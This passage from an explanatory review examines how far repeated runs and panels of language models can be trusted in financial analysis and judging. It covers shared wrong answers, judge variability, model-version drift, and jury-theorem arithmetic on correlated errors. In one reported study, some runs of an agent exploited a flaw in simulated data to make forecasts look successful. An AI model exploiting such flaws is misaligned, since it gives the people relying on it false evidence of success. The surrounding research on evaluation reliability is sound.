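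Zhang and colleagues used some sets of runs to estimate which answers a model tended to give to each question. They then simulated independent votes and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in other sets where the majority was wrong. The simulated agreement was 81–93% of the real agreement on the science questions and 59–78% on the mathematics questions. It was only about 34–55% when the simulation spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers. A stable tendency to give one particular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement on wrong answers.

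The researchers then ran five open-weight models on both kinds of question with a fixed procedure. The favourite wrong answers accounted for nearly all the agreement in all ten combinations of model and question type. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, in which the students' prompts varied, and different prompts may favour different wrong answers. The results therefore don't show that open-weight models differ from GPT-4.1. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the favourites to vary between sets of runs, the gap on the mathematics questions more than closed.

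The analysis does not explain why a model favours one answer over others. The cause could be a common error in the training data or a question worded in a way that leads to a particular mistake. Either way, going from ten runs to a hundred gives a user a better estimate of how strongly the model prefers an answer, but no new evidence about whether the answer is right.

### Agents that find the same false pattern

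Financial data can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave research agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight series that might predict them. Each agent could write code and try out models, and then had to say whether its forecasts would beat the average of past returns. Liu knew whether a predictor existed because he had generated the data.

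In 110 samples, none of the eight series had any predictive power. The table shows how often the agents claimed success anyway, and how often three runs on the same data agreed. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 160 samples, only some of which had a real predictor. In that experiment, Liu added one sentence saying either that earlier research made success unlikely or that it had found a genuine signal.

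| Agent | Three runs agree (20 samples, no predictor) | Claims success (110 samples, no predictor) | Claims success after sceptical / no / optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 34% | 32% / 46% / 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 16% | 19% / 38% / 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 44% | 34% / 68% / 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 35% | not tested |

A conventional statistical test, corrected for trying several predictors, gave a false alarm in 8% of the same 110 samples. An agent can therefore give fairly repeatable answers and still raise false alarms far more often than a standard test. The agents' agreement figures of 70–85% include correct conclusions as well as false ones, so they don't measure how often the agents repeated a false claim.

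The likely reason is that every run uses the same data. With eight candidates, one will often look useful by chance. In about half of the 80 main samples without a predictor, the best candidate passed a 5% significance test before any correction. A second run can find the same accidental pattern and accept it again. Liu estimates that only 26% of the variation in Opus's conclusions came from differences between runs on the same data (46% for Terra), and the rest from differences between samples. Fresh data would usually reveal that the pattern was accidental, but rerunning the agent on the old data cannot.

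The added sentence moved the conclusions by 29 to 53 percentage points, although the data were identical. The simulated returns sometimes repeated, and some of Terra's models exploited this flaw. When Liu counted those runs again in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap for Terra was still 42 points. If a bank's prompt mentions that management expects margins to recover, every run could shift in a similar way, and the runs would agree with one another.

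A different sentence told the agents to claim success only if they could reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, accounting for everything they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3% for the three commercial agents, but they also missed more real predictors. When a weak predictor existed, Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, Terra's from 71% to 15% and Sol's from 59% to 6%. The sentence seems to have raised the agents' standard of evidence more than it changed their ability to tell a signal from noise. Liu found no clear advantage for the agents over the conventional test even without the sentence, once the test was allowed as many false alarms as the agents.

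### Precise forecasts of the wrong size

A model's repeated answers can be almost identical and still be far from their target. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They called the model three times for each of 6,075 real survey answers from 2002 to 2025.

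About 96% of the variance in the model's scores came from differences between survey answers, and about 4% from differences between calls with the same prompt. Three calls typically differed by about two points. The reliability of their average was 0.985, so random variation between calls made up only 1.5% of the average's variance.

Yet the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the CFOs' actual answers. The standard correction for noise suggests that even an unlimited number of calls would raise this only to about 27.3%. Information about each CFO helped far more. The model's scores explained 10% of the variation among CFOs with no earlier answers in the prompt, and 49% among those with more than three. For the first group, the model gave nearly the same score to everyone in a given quarter, with about one-fourth of the spread of the real CFOs' answers.

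Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a CFO knows things about orders and costs that are not public. The target was the CFO's opinion, so even a perfect match would not show how the economy later performed. Graham and colleagues say they were not testing forecasts of outcomes.

In judging, too, the most repeatable model is not necessarily the one whose ratings are closest to people's. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025) had three models rate 2,184 arguments that managers of Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft made in calls with analysts. The models scored each argument for strength, specificity, persuasiveness and objectivity, three times at each temperature. The kappa here is a version for three or more sets of ratings, and its ranges cover the four qualities.

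| Model | Kappa between runs, default temperature | Kappa between runs, temperature 0.3 | Matches human label, default | Matches human label, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56–0.71 | 0.83–0.90 | 53% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.64–0.77 | 0.87–0.89 | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36–0.47 | 0.63–0.75 | 62% | 64% |

Llama was the least repeatable of the three models and matched the human labels most often. Lowering the temperature made all three much more repeatable but barely increased their agreement with the human labels. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, and that answer often differed from the human label.

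The labels are an imperfect standard, because persuasiveness is partly a matter of taste and the people who labelled the arguments agreed with one another less than the models' runs did. So GPT-4o was not necessarily wrong on the other 46%, but we can't tell from its high kappa whether it was.

### How much a judge's verdict varies

Repetition is still useful, because a single verdict from a judge can be noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on 29 general tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one.

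The average combines two different groups of tasks. On about half of the tasks the judges were nearly constant, with 2.9% of verdicts in the minority, compared with 23.6% on the other half. Across all tasks, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. It would be sensible to run every comparison a few times and use further runs, or an analyst's time, on those where the verdict changes.

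Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on more unequal reports should vary less. The order of the answers changed at random between repeats, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than chance. The study goes too far in calling the minority verdicts incorrect, because it compared each verdict with the judge's own majority and not with a correct answer. The 11 runs therefore recover the judge's usual verdict, which may or may not be correct.

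Even the majority verdict from repeated runs changed in 5 of 20 cases when Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A bank can learn more from ten runs spread over several wordings than from ten runs of a single wording.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some remained because the way a provider's computers group and process requests can slightly change the calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

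*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured how consistently models repeat their answers on financial tasks at IBM. Five models answered questions about the annual filings of three American banks, wrote client summaries and turned requests into database queries, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, did so in only 12.5% of runs. The test counted any difference in wording, so a model could fail it while giving the same figures and conclusions every time.

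Khatchadourian and Franco recommend small models for regulated work because auditors may need to reproduce an output exactly. That is a reasonable requirement for an audit trail, although results from one very large model are weak evidence about size in general. Repeatability is not a reason to trust the small models' analysis, since a program that always printed "operating profit rose" would pass the same test. The two authors state that they measured repeatability and did not measure correctness.

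### Repeats months apart

All of these experiments, even those in *LLM Output Drift*, compared runs under fixed settings, usually close together in time. A bank that grades reports all year faces a further problem, because the service behind a model's name may change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A provider can keep the model but change how it delivers it, for example through new safety filters or default settings. Or it can replace the model and send requests under the old name to its successor.

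Replacing a model can change the results far more than random variation does. The best evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review machine learning conference submissions using the official form. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, placed 82% of the main sample on the accepting side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, placed 12% there, given the same papers and prompt. When Guo reran each version, only one paper per version switched sides.

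In a larger test on 183 randomly chosen papers, the acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between the two Opus versions. It fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not narrow the gap between the Opus versions, as Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%.

The criticisms changed as well as the scores. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the criticisms alone. The share of papers it placed on the accepting side was 35 percentage points lower when it read Opus 5.5's criticisms than when it read Opus 4.6's. After the reviews were rewritten in neutral wording, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. The papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses in both. The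 newer version may therefore have been the more thorough reader, but that would not help a bank that set its pass mark using the older one.

Changing the Opus version affected rankings less than pass rates. On 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version on the main sample. After an upgrade, a bank that only ranks its reports may get similar rankings, while one with a fixed pass mark may start rejecting most of its research.

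Newer judges are sometimes more lenient than the ones they replace. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open-weight models on research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, and the evidence on the newer Gemma model was unclear. The newer Mistral model was only slightly more lenient on average, but 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from the older model's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested on essays. Agreement with human graders clearly changed in four of them, rising in some and falling in others. An upgrade can therefore make a judge better or worse, and the model's name does not indicate which.

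These were changes between versions with different names. Unannounced changes to a single version are harder to study, and there is less evidence for them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect was strong in May but exactly zero in all eight June repeats. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but it is a single case, and a technical fault might also explain the zeros.

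*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a subtler change in another model between June and August. One part of the bias it measured halved and another stayed the same, although the researchers requested the same fixed version both times. The paper says that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior. A single overall score could have hidden the change.

If average scores rise between March and September, a bank needs to know whether its reports improved or its judge changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human grades and having the current judge score some of them regularly. The items and their grades never change, so if the judge's scores for them shift by more than the usual random variation, the judge must have changed. Liu took a similar precaution with Sol and Terra, which OpenAI supplied only under undated names. Before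 testing the 5% rule, Liu planned to run the original prompt again alongside the new one. The original prompt's false alarm rates were now 20% and 41%, close enough to the earlier 16% and 44% to suggest that the models had not changed much.

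## The arithmetic of agreement between models

Rerunning one model can't remove its tendencies, so a bank might ask several different models instead. The case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who argued in 1785 that a majority of fairly reliable voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. A panel of language models gets less of that gain the more often its members are wrong about the same things.

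### Condorcet's jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) sets out the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. There are two options, one of them correct, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows, provided that number is odd.

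If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 95.0% with 15. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With more tosses, the share of heads tends to be closer to 70% and is less likely to fall below half.

Independence means that an error by one voter makes an error by another no more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even voters who never confer share evidence, methods and circumstances, which usually makes their errors positively correlated. Models in separate sessions may likewise read the same filing, follow the same prompt and have learned from much of the same text.

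### Three models on a yes-or-no question

Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether the example company's operating profit rose. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- all three are right: 0.7³ = 34.3%
- exactly two are right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%
- exactly one is right: 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 18.9%
- none is right: 0.3³ = 2.7%

All three models are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so they are unanimous on 37.0%. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 34.3/37.0 = 92.7% of the time. Exactly two models are right on another 44.1% of questions, a figure that includes a factor of 3 because any of the three can be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4% of the time.

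Now suppose the error correlation, ρ, is 0.5. The chance that two given models are both wrong rises from 0.3² = 9% to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 19.5%. So when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time instead of 30%.

Such a correlation can arise because some questions are harder than others. Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. All models have the same $p$ on that question, and they err independently of one another. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) and *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) both let $p$ vary between questions according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean here is 0.7, and its concentration $c$ is low when most values lie near 0 or 1. The error correlation is $1/(c+1)$, so a concentration of 1 gives 0.5.

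The chance that all three models are right is the average of $p^3$ over all questions:

$$E[p^3] = \frac{0.7 \times 1.7 \times 2.7}{1 \times 2 \times 3} = 0.5355$$

This is the same as 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9. One model is right 70% of the time. If it is right, the question is probably an easy one, so the next model is right 85% of the time, and if both are right, the last is right 90% of the time. The chances of three errors and of exactly two right answers follow in the same way:

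$$E[(1-p)^3] = \frac{0.3 \times 1.3 \times 2.3}{1 \times 2 \times 3} = 0.1495$$

$$3E[p^2(1-p)] = 3 \times \frac{0.7 \times 1.7 \times 0.3}{1 \times 2 \times 3} = 0.1785$$

Exactly one model is right in the remaining 13.65% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 53.55% |
| Exactly two right | 44.1% | 17.85% |
| Exactly one right | 18.9% | 13.65% |
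| None right | 2.7% | 14.95% |
| Panel is unanimous | 37.0% | 68.5% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 92.7% | 78.2% |
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 71.4% |
| Majority is right when the vote is 2–1 | 70.0% | 56.7% |

Correlation makes agreement more common and less informative. The models now agree on almost twice as many questions, but about 22% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, up from 7%. The majority verdict is barely more accurate than a single model's. A bank that sees only the votes might easily prefer the correlated panel because its votes are unanimous more often.

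A good panel should disagree quite often. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. Much less disagreement than this can be a sign of correlated errors, although easy questions would also reduce disagreement.

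For the same reason, unanimity in a large panel can be weaker evidence than a large majority with a few dissenters. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that when a systemic failure is possible, more unanimous support can lower confidence in a conclusion. Suppose a shared fault makes all 20 advisers give the same wrong answer on 1% of questions. They would be unanimously right on about 12% of questions and unanimously wrong on 1%, so about 8% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. An 18–2 vote can happen only when the fault is absent, so the majority is almost certainly right.

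### The effective number of votes

The effect of correlation can be measured by the number of independent models that would be as useful as the panel. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, and $a$ is the models' average accuracy, then a single score has a variance of $a(1-a)$, or 0.21 in the example. The share of right answers among $k$ independent models has a variance of $a(1-a)/k$.

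When errors are correlated, every pair of models adds a covariance of $\rho\,a(1-a)$. There are $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs, so the variance of the share becomes

$$\frac{k\,a(1-a) + k(k-1)\rho\,a(1-a)}{k^2} = \frac{a(1-a)}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho]$$

The effective number of votes is the size $n$ of an independent panel with the same variance. Setting $a(1-a)/n$ equal to the expression above gives

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

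In the example, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes. Nine models with the same correlation would give 1.8 votes, and a hundred would give 1.98. However many models the bank adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 would limit a panel to ten votes, and *Odds Law* (2026) notes that a panel of a thousand would be close to that limit.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often has a surprisingly low maximum. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine model judges and finds that they are worth about two independent ones.

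The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, and it can be used to estimate the majority's accuracy but not to calculate it exactly. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes this estimate with a normal approximation. For 1.5 effective votes and 70% individual accuracy, the approximation gives a majority accuracy of 70.4%, compared with the exact figure of 71.4% in the example.

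### Why more models don't remove the errors

In Condorcet's theorem, a large majority is nearly certain to be right because every voter is better than chance on every question. The models in the example are better than chance on average, but below 50% on the hardest 27% of questions. As the panel grows, its majority becomes almost always wrong on those questions and almost always right on the rest. *Odds Law* proves that, in general, a large panel's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half. The majority's accuracy in the example therefore cannot exceed about 72.8%, so even a thousand of these models would do worse than three independent ones.

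Shared evidence imposes a similar limit. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) distinguish errors in reading the evidence from errors caused by misleading evidence. Adding jurors reduces only the first kind, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, even if the jurors are very competent. If filings that describe margin pressure as temporary are wrong 20% of the time, and nothing else in them shows which ones are wrong, a panel that reads them perfectly will also be wrong 20% of the time.

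This limit matters less for operating profit, because the filing contains the figures needed to work it out. The models can all get it wrong only by misreading or miscalculating, and a better model could get it right. For a forecast or other judgement about the future, the panel may need evidence from outside the filing.

### What the correlation leaves out

Correlation is measured between two models at a time, but the result of a three-model vote depends on how all three answer together. Panels whose members have the same accuracy and nearly the same correlation can therefore perform quite differently. Sasahara and colleagues show this with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30% and none on 20%. Their error correlation is about 0.52, but the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent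 advisers of the same accuracy.

The majority does well because whenever an adviser is wrong, either the other two are right and outvote it, or all three are wrong. But a unanimous verdict from this panel is right only 50/70 = 71.4% of the time, while the majority in a 2–1 vote is always right. A bank that accepted unanimous verdicts and sent split ones to an analyst would therefore accept every wrong verdict and review only correct ones. This case is artificial, but it shows that a more accurate majority doesn't guarantee more reliable unanimous verdicts.

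Models' answers can also be correlated because the models tend to follow a common source. Karge considers an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with probability π, and shows that the correlation is π² if the leader is as accurate as the voters. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means that each voter copies the leader about 71% of the time. For language models, the leader might be a widely repeated view in their training data.

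| Panel of three, each right 70% of the time | Error correlation | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| Difficulty varies between questions | 0.50 | 71.4% | 78.2% |
| Models often copy one source | 0.50 | 71.7% | 77.9% |
| Sasahara and colleagues' example | 0.52 | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The copying panel gives nearly the same results as the one with varying difficulty, so the worked example doesn't depend much on the choice of a Beta distribution. The two sets of results would differ more for larger panels. If the models copy a source this often, the majority of a very large panel gives the source's answer even when that answer is wrong, so the majority's accuracy falls back to the source's 70%.

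The correlation may also differ between good and bad reports, which a single average would hide. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when judges' errors are more correlated on bad items. In an extreme case, three judges each approve 80% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, and half of all reports are bad. If the judges err independently on good reports but always vote together on bad ones, they unanimously approve 51.2% of good reports and 30% of bad ones. About 63% of the reports they all approve are good, compared with 73% of those that a single judge approves.

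### Questions with many possible answers

When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. If there are many possible answers, the models can give different wrong ones, so agreement can be much stronger evidence that they are right.

Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* captures this with one more quantity, $s$, the chance that a model that errs picks the common wrong answer. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. For all $k$ models to agree on a wrong answer, they must all err and all pick the common one. The probability of this is the shared-error floor:

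$$\text{floor} = s^k \times E[(1-p)^k]$$

On these questions the models all give the same wrong answer, so no rule based on agreement can detect the error. In the worked example, all three models err on 14.95% of questions. With $s = 0.5$, the floor is 0.5³ × 14.95% = 1.9%. With $s = 1$, it is 14.95%.

A buy-or-sell call has $s = 1$ because there is only one wrong answer. If the shares later fall, every wrong answer was "buy". A computed figure can have a much smaller $s$, because a misplaced digit, a figure from the wrong column and a wrong formula all give different results. With the same accuracy, the same correlation and $s = 0.5$, a unanimous answer would be right 53.55/(53.55 + 1.87) = 96.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the buy-or-sell call.

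Disagreement also becomes more useful. With $s = 0.5$, the three models all give different answers on about 18% of questions, so the bank knows to check those. At least two models agree on the right answer on 71.4% of questions and on the same wrong answer on 10.9%. If the questions were yes-or-no, the majority would be wrong on 28.6% of them.

The wording of a question can therefore change how strong the evidence from agreement is. "What was operating profit in each year?" has many more possible wrong answers than "Did operating profit rise?", which has only one. Three models that all reply 48 million for the first year and 46 million for the second thus provide better evidence that profit fell than three that only reply "no".

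However, $s$ isn't always small for a calculation. Models that wrongly apply last year's 12% margin to this year's revenue will all arrive at 55.2 million. Models may also share a convention, such as reporting operating profit before restructuring charges when the expected answer is the profit after those charges. Liu found errors of this kind in answers to science questions. On one question, four models all gave energy per mole when the expected answer was energy per gram.

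When a question has several popular wrong answers, Liu replaces $s^k$ with the sum of $s_j^k$, where $s_j$ is the chance that an erring model picks wrong answer $j$. If an erring model picks each of two wrong answers half the time, the floor in the example is 2 × 0.5³ × 14.95% = 3.7%.

Averaging $s$ across questions can also make the floor look too low. Suppose half of the questions have one tempting mistake, so models that err on them always agree, while models that err on the other half never agree. Both halves are equally difficult. The average $s$ is 0.5, which gives a floor of 1.9%. But the true floor is half of 14.95%, or 7.5%, because all the shared errors fall on the first half. A bank that estimates $s$ from a mixture of simple calculations and judgements could make this error.

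### Why omissions cause no disagreement

All three models may omit the example company's non-recurring contract from their memos. If they do, the bank will find no disagreement about the contract when it compares the memos claim by claim.

In the formula, leaving out the contract is a yes-or-no error with $s = 1$, because all the models that make it err in the same way. Liu describes a similar case in chemistry, where four models named the right product but all left out the same details about how its atoms are arranged in space.

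Even independent models can easily miss the same fact. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of mentioning the contract. If they are independent, all three leave it out 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, this rises to 53.55%. If the bank gives every model the same summary of the filing, without the note about the contract, all three will leave it out every time.

A majority vote can make the problem worse. If the models are independent, at least one mentions the contract 65.7% of the time, but at least two mention it only 21.6% of the time. A system that merges the memos by keeping only the points most of them share would therefore usually drop the contract even when one model had found it. Keeping every point any model raises, and checking each against the filing, would preserve it.

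## How often different models make the same mistake

The value of agreement between models depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer. Researchers have measured both, mostly outside finance and on questions with an answer key. The results vary widely. In one study, when four models agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics problems but 70.2% of the time on ten-option exam questions.

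### Wrong answers on exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

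When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Even unrelated models would match more often than chance when one wrong option is tempting, so not every shared error shows that the models are alike, though shared errors harm a panel equally whatever their cause.

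Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so someone choosing a panel of judges from different companies could have included both.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after adjusting for a shared developer. On HELM, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to a pair's match rate, while the rate was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 points, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Kim and colleagues suggest that better models may tend to choose wrong options that are nearly right. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because the best models would all choose the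 correct option and be marked wrong.

Shared errors also distort judging. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's own answers as the key for grading other models, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, and they are both right on 55. Both are then wrong on 15. If their answers match on 60% of those, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer might sometimes notice its own mistake, so grading only against the judge's answers may exaggerate the problem.

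### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one pair would have been expected to fool all nine. On 29 of the 51, they also chose the same wrong label, so they were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still informative. But 9.1% of the unanimous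 verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from nine independent judges with the same accuracy.

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets and simulated what independent judges with the same error rates would have achieved.

| Task | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
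| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of events | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two chat answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights. The best stable method closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

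Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, but that explains only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Groups of ten human labels were worth an estimated 5.79 votes on the main set, although this comparison somewhat favours people because their labels also defined the correct answer.

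Comparing a panel with the best single judge is demanding, since a bank needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, using a panel at least keeps the bank from relying on a poor judge by accident, but a panel seldom beats its best member. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95% of trios on exam questions, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. In every trio, another member was right on at least one question that the best member missed, but the vote usually lost more right answers than it gained. The models' accuracy varied a lot, and two weak models often outvote a strong one.

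### Models that solve the problem themselves

The best evidence for consensus comes from *LLMs as a Jury*, in which Liu had models solve problems instead of grading solutions. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A "jury" of three models from other companies then solved the problem once each, without seeing Qwen's solutions or one another's. Liu selected the Qwen solution whose final answer matched the most jury answers, and compared this method with resampling, which takes the most common answer among Qwen's 12.

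On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the jury picked a right answer 17 times (56.7%) and resampling 11 times (36.7%). None of the 12 solutions was right for the other 13 problems, so the jury picked a right answer whenever there was one. When Qwen scored its own solutions and picked the best, it was right nine times. On 674 olympiad problems, the jury scored 72.6% and resampling 65.4%. The gap on the graduate science questions of GPQA was 2.6 points, which could be chance.

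Some of this gain may have come from the other models being better at mathematics than Qwen. To keep average accuracy equal, Liu compared mixed panels with repeated runs of the same models. The clearest evidence that variety itself helps is a gain of 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the change was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

The jury also did at least as well as four verifiers, which are models trained specifically to score solutions. On a set of 500 competition problems, it selected the right answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8–95.6% for the verifiers. On GPQA, it scored 35.9% and they scored 26.8–32.3%. Its lead over the best verifier could be due to chance on both tests, but the jury needed no training data.

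Liu also had four models, the three solvers and Qwen, answer the questions directly. The last column gives the shared-error floor, which is how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

| Questions | Most common answer right | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answer right | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
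| Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Ten-option exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

A low floor can hide a high error rate among unanimous answers. The 3.0% for GPQA is a share of all 198 questions, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 of them and wrong on six of those, or 23%. The 23% matters more to a bank that acts on unanimous answers. Liu describes the floor as near zero in competition mathematics, which fits the results for MATH-500 and AIME (though the 100% is based on ten problems). The floor was higher on the olympiad problems than in science.

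Liu checked the six shared errors on GPQA and found that in two of them the marking program had rejected correct answers because of their format. The panel's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also surprisingly low for models of this generation, so the program may have rejected other correct answers, and the true floors may be lower. The other four GPQA errors were real. In one, all four models tried to calculate how many times a particle circles inside an accelerator, set up the count the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

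Agreement also helped predict whether computer code was correct. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs from the same inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, 95.2% passed a separate set of tests. The pass rate was 52.9% for the programs that the panel selected on problems where the four didn't all agree, but there were only 17 such problems.

### Agreement about pupils' mistakes

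Models can agree closely on an interpretation that careful human readers reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 transcripts of 100 exchanges between mathematics tutors and pupils. For each exchange, the models had to say why the pupil had gone wrong. They could choose from five explanations, such as a gap in understanding or a slip in applying the right method, or answer that the transcript didn't contain enough information to tell.

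Two researchers labelled the same exchanges independently and then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
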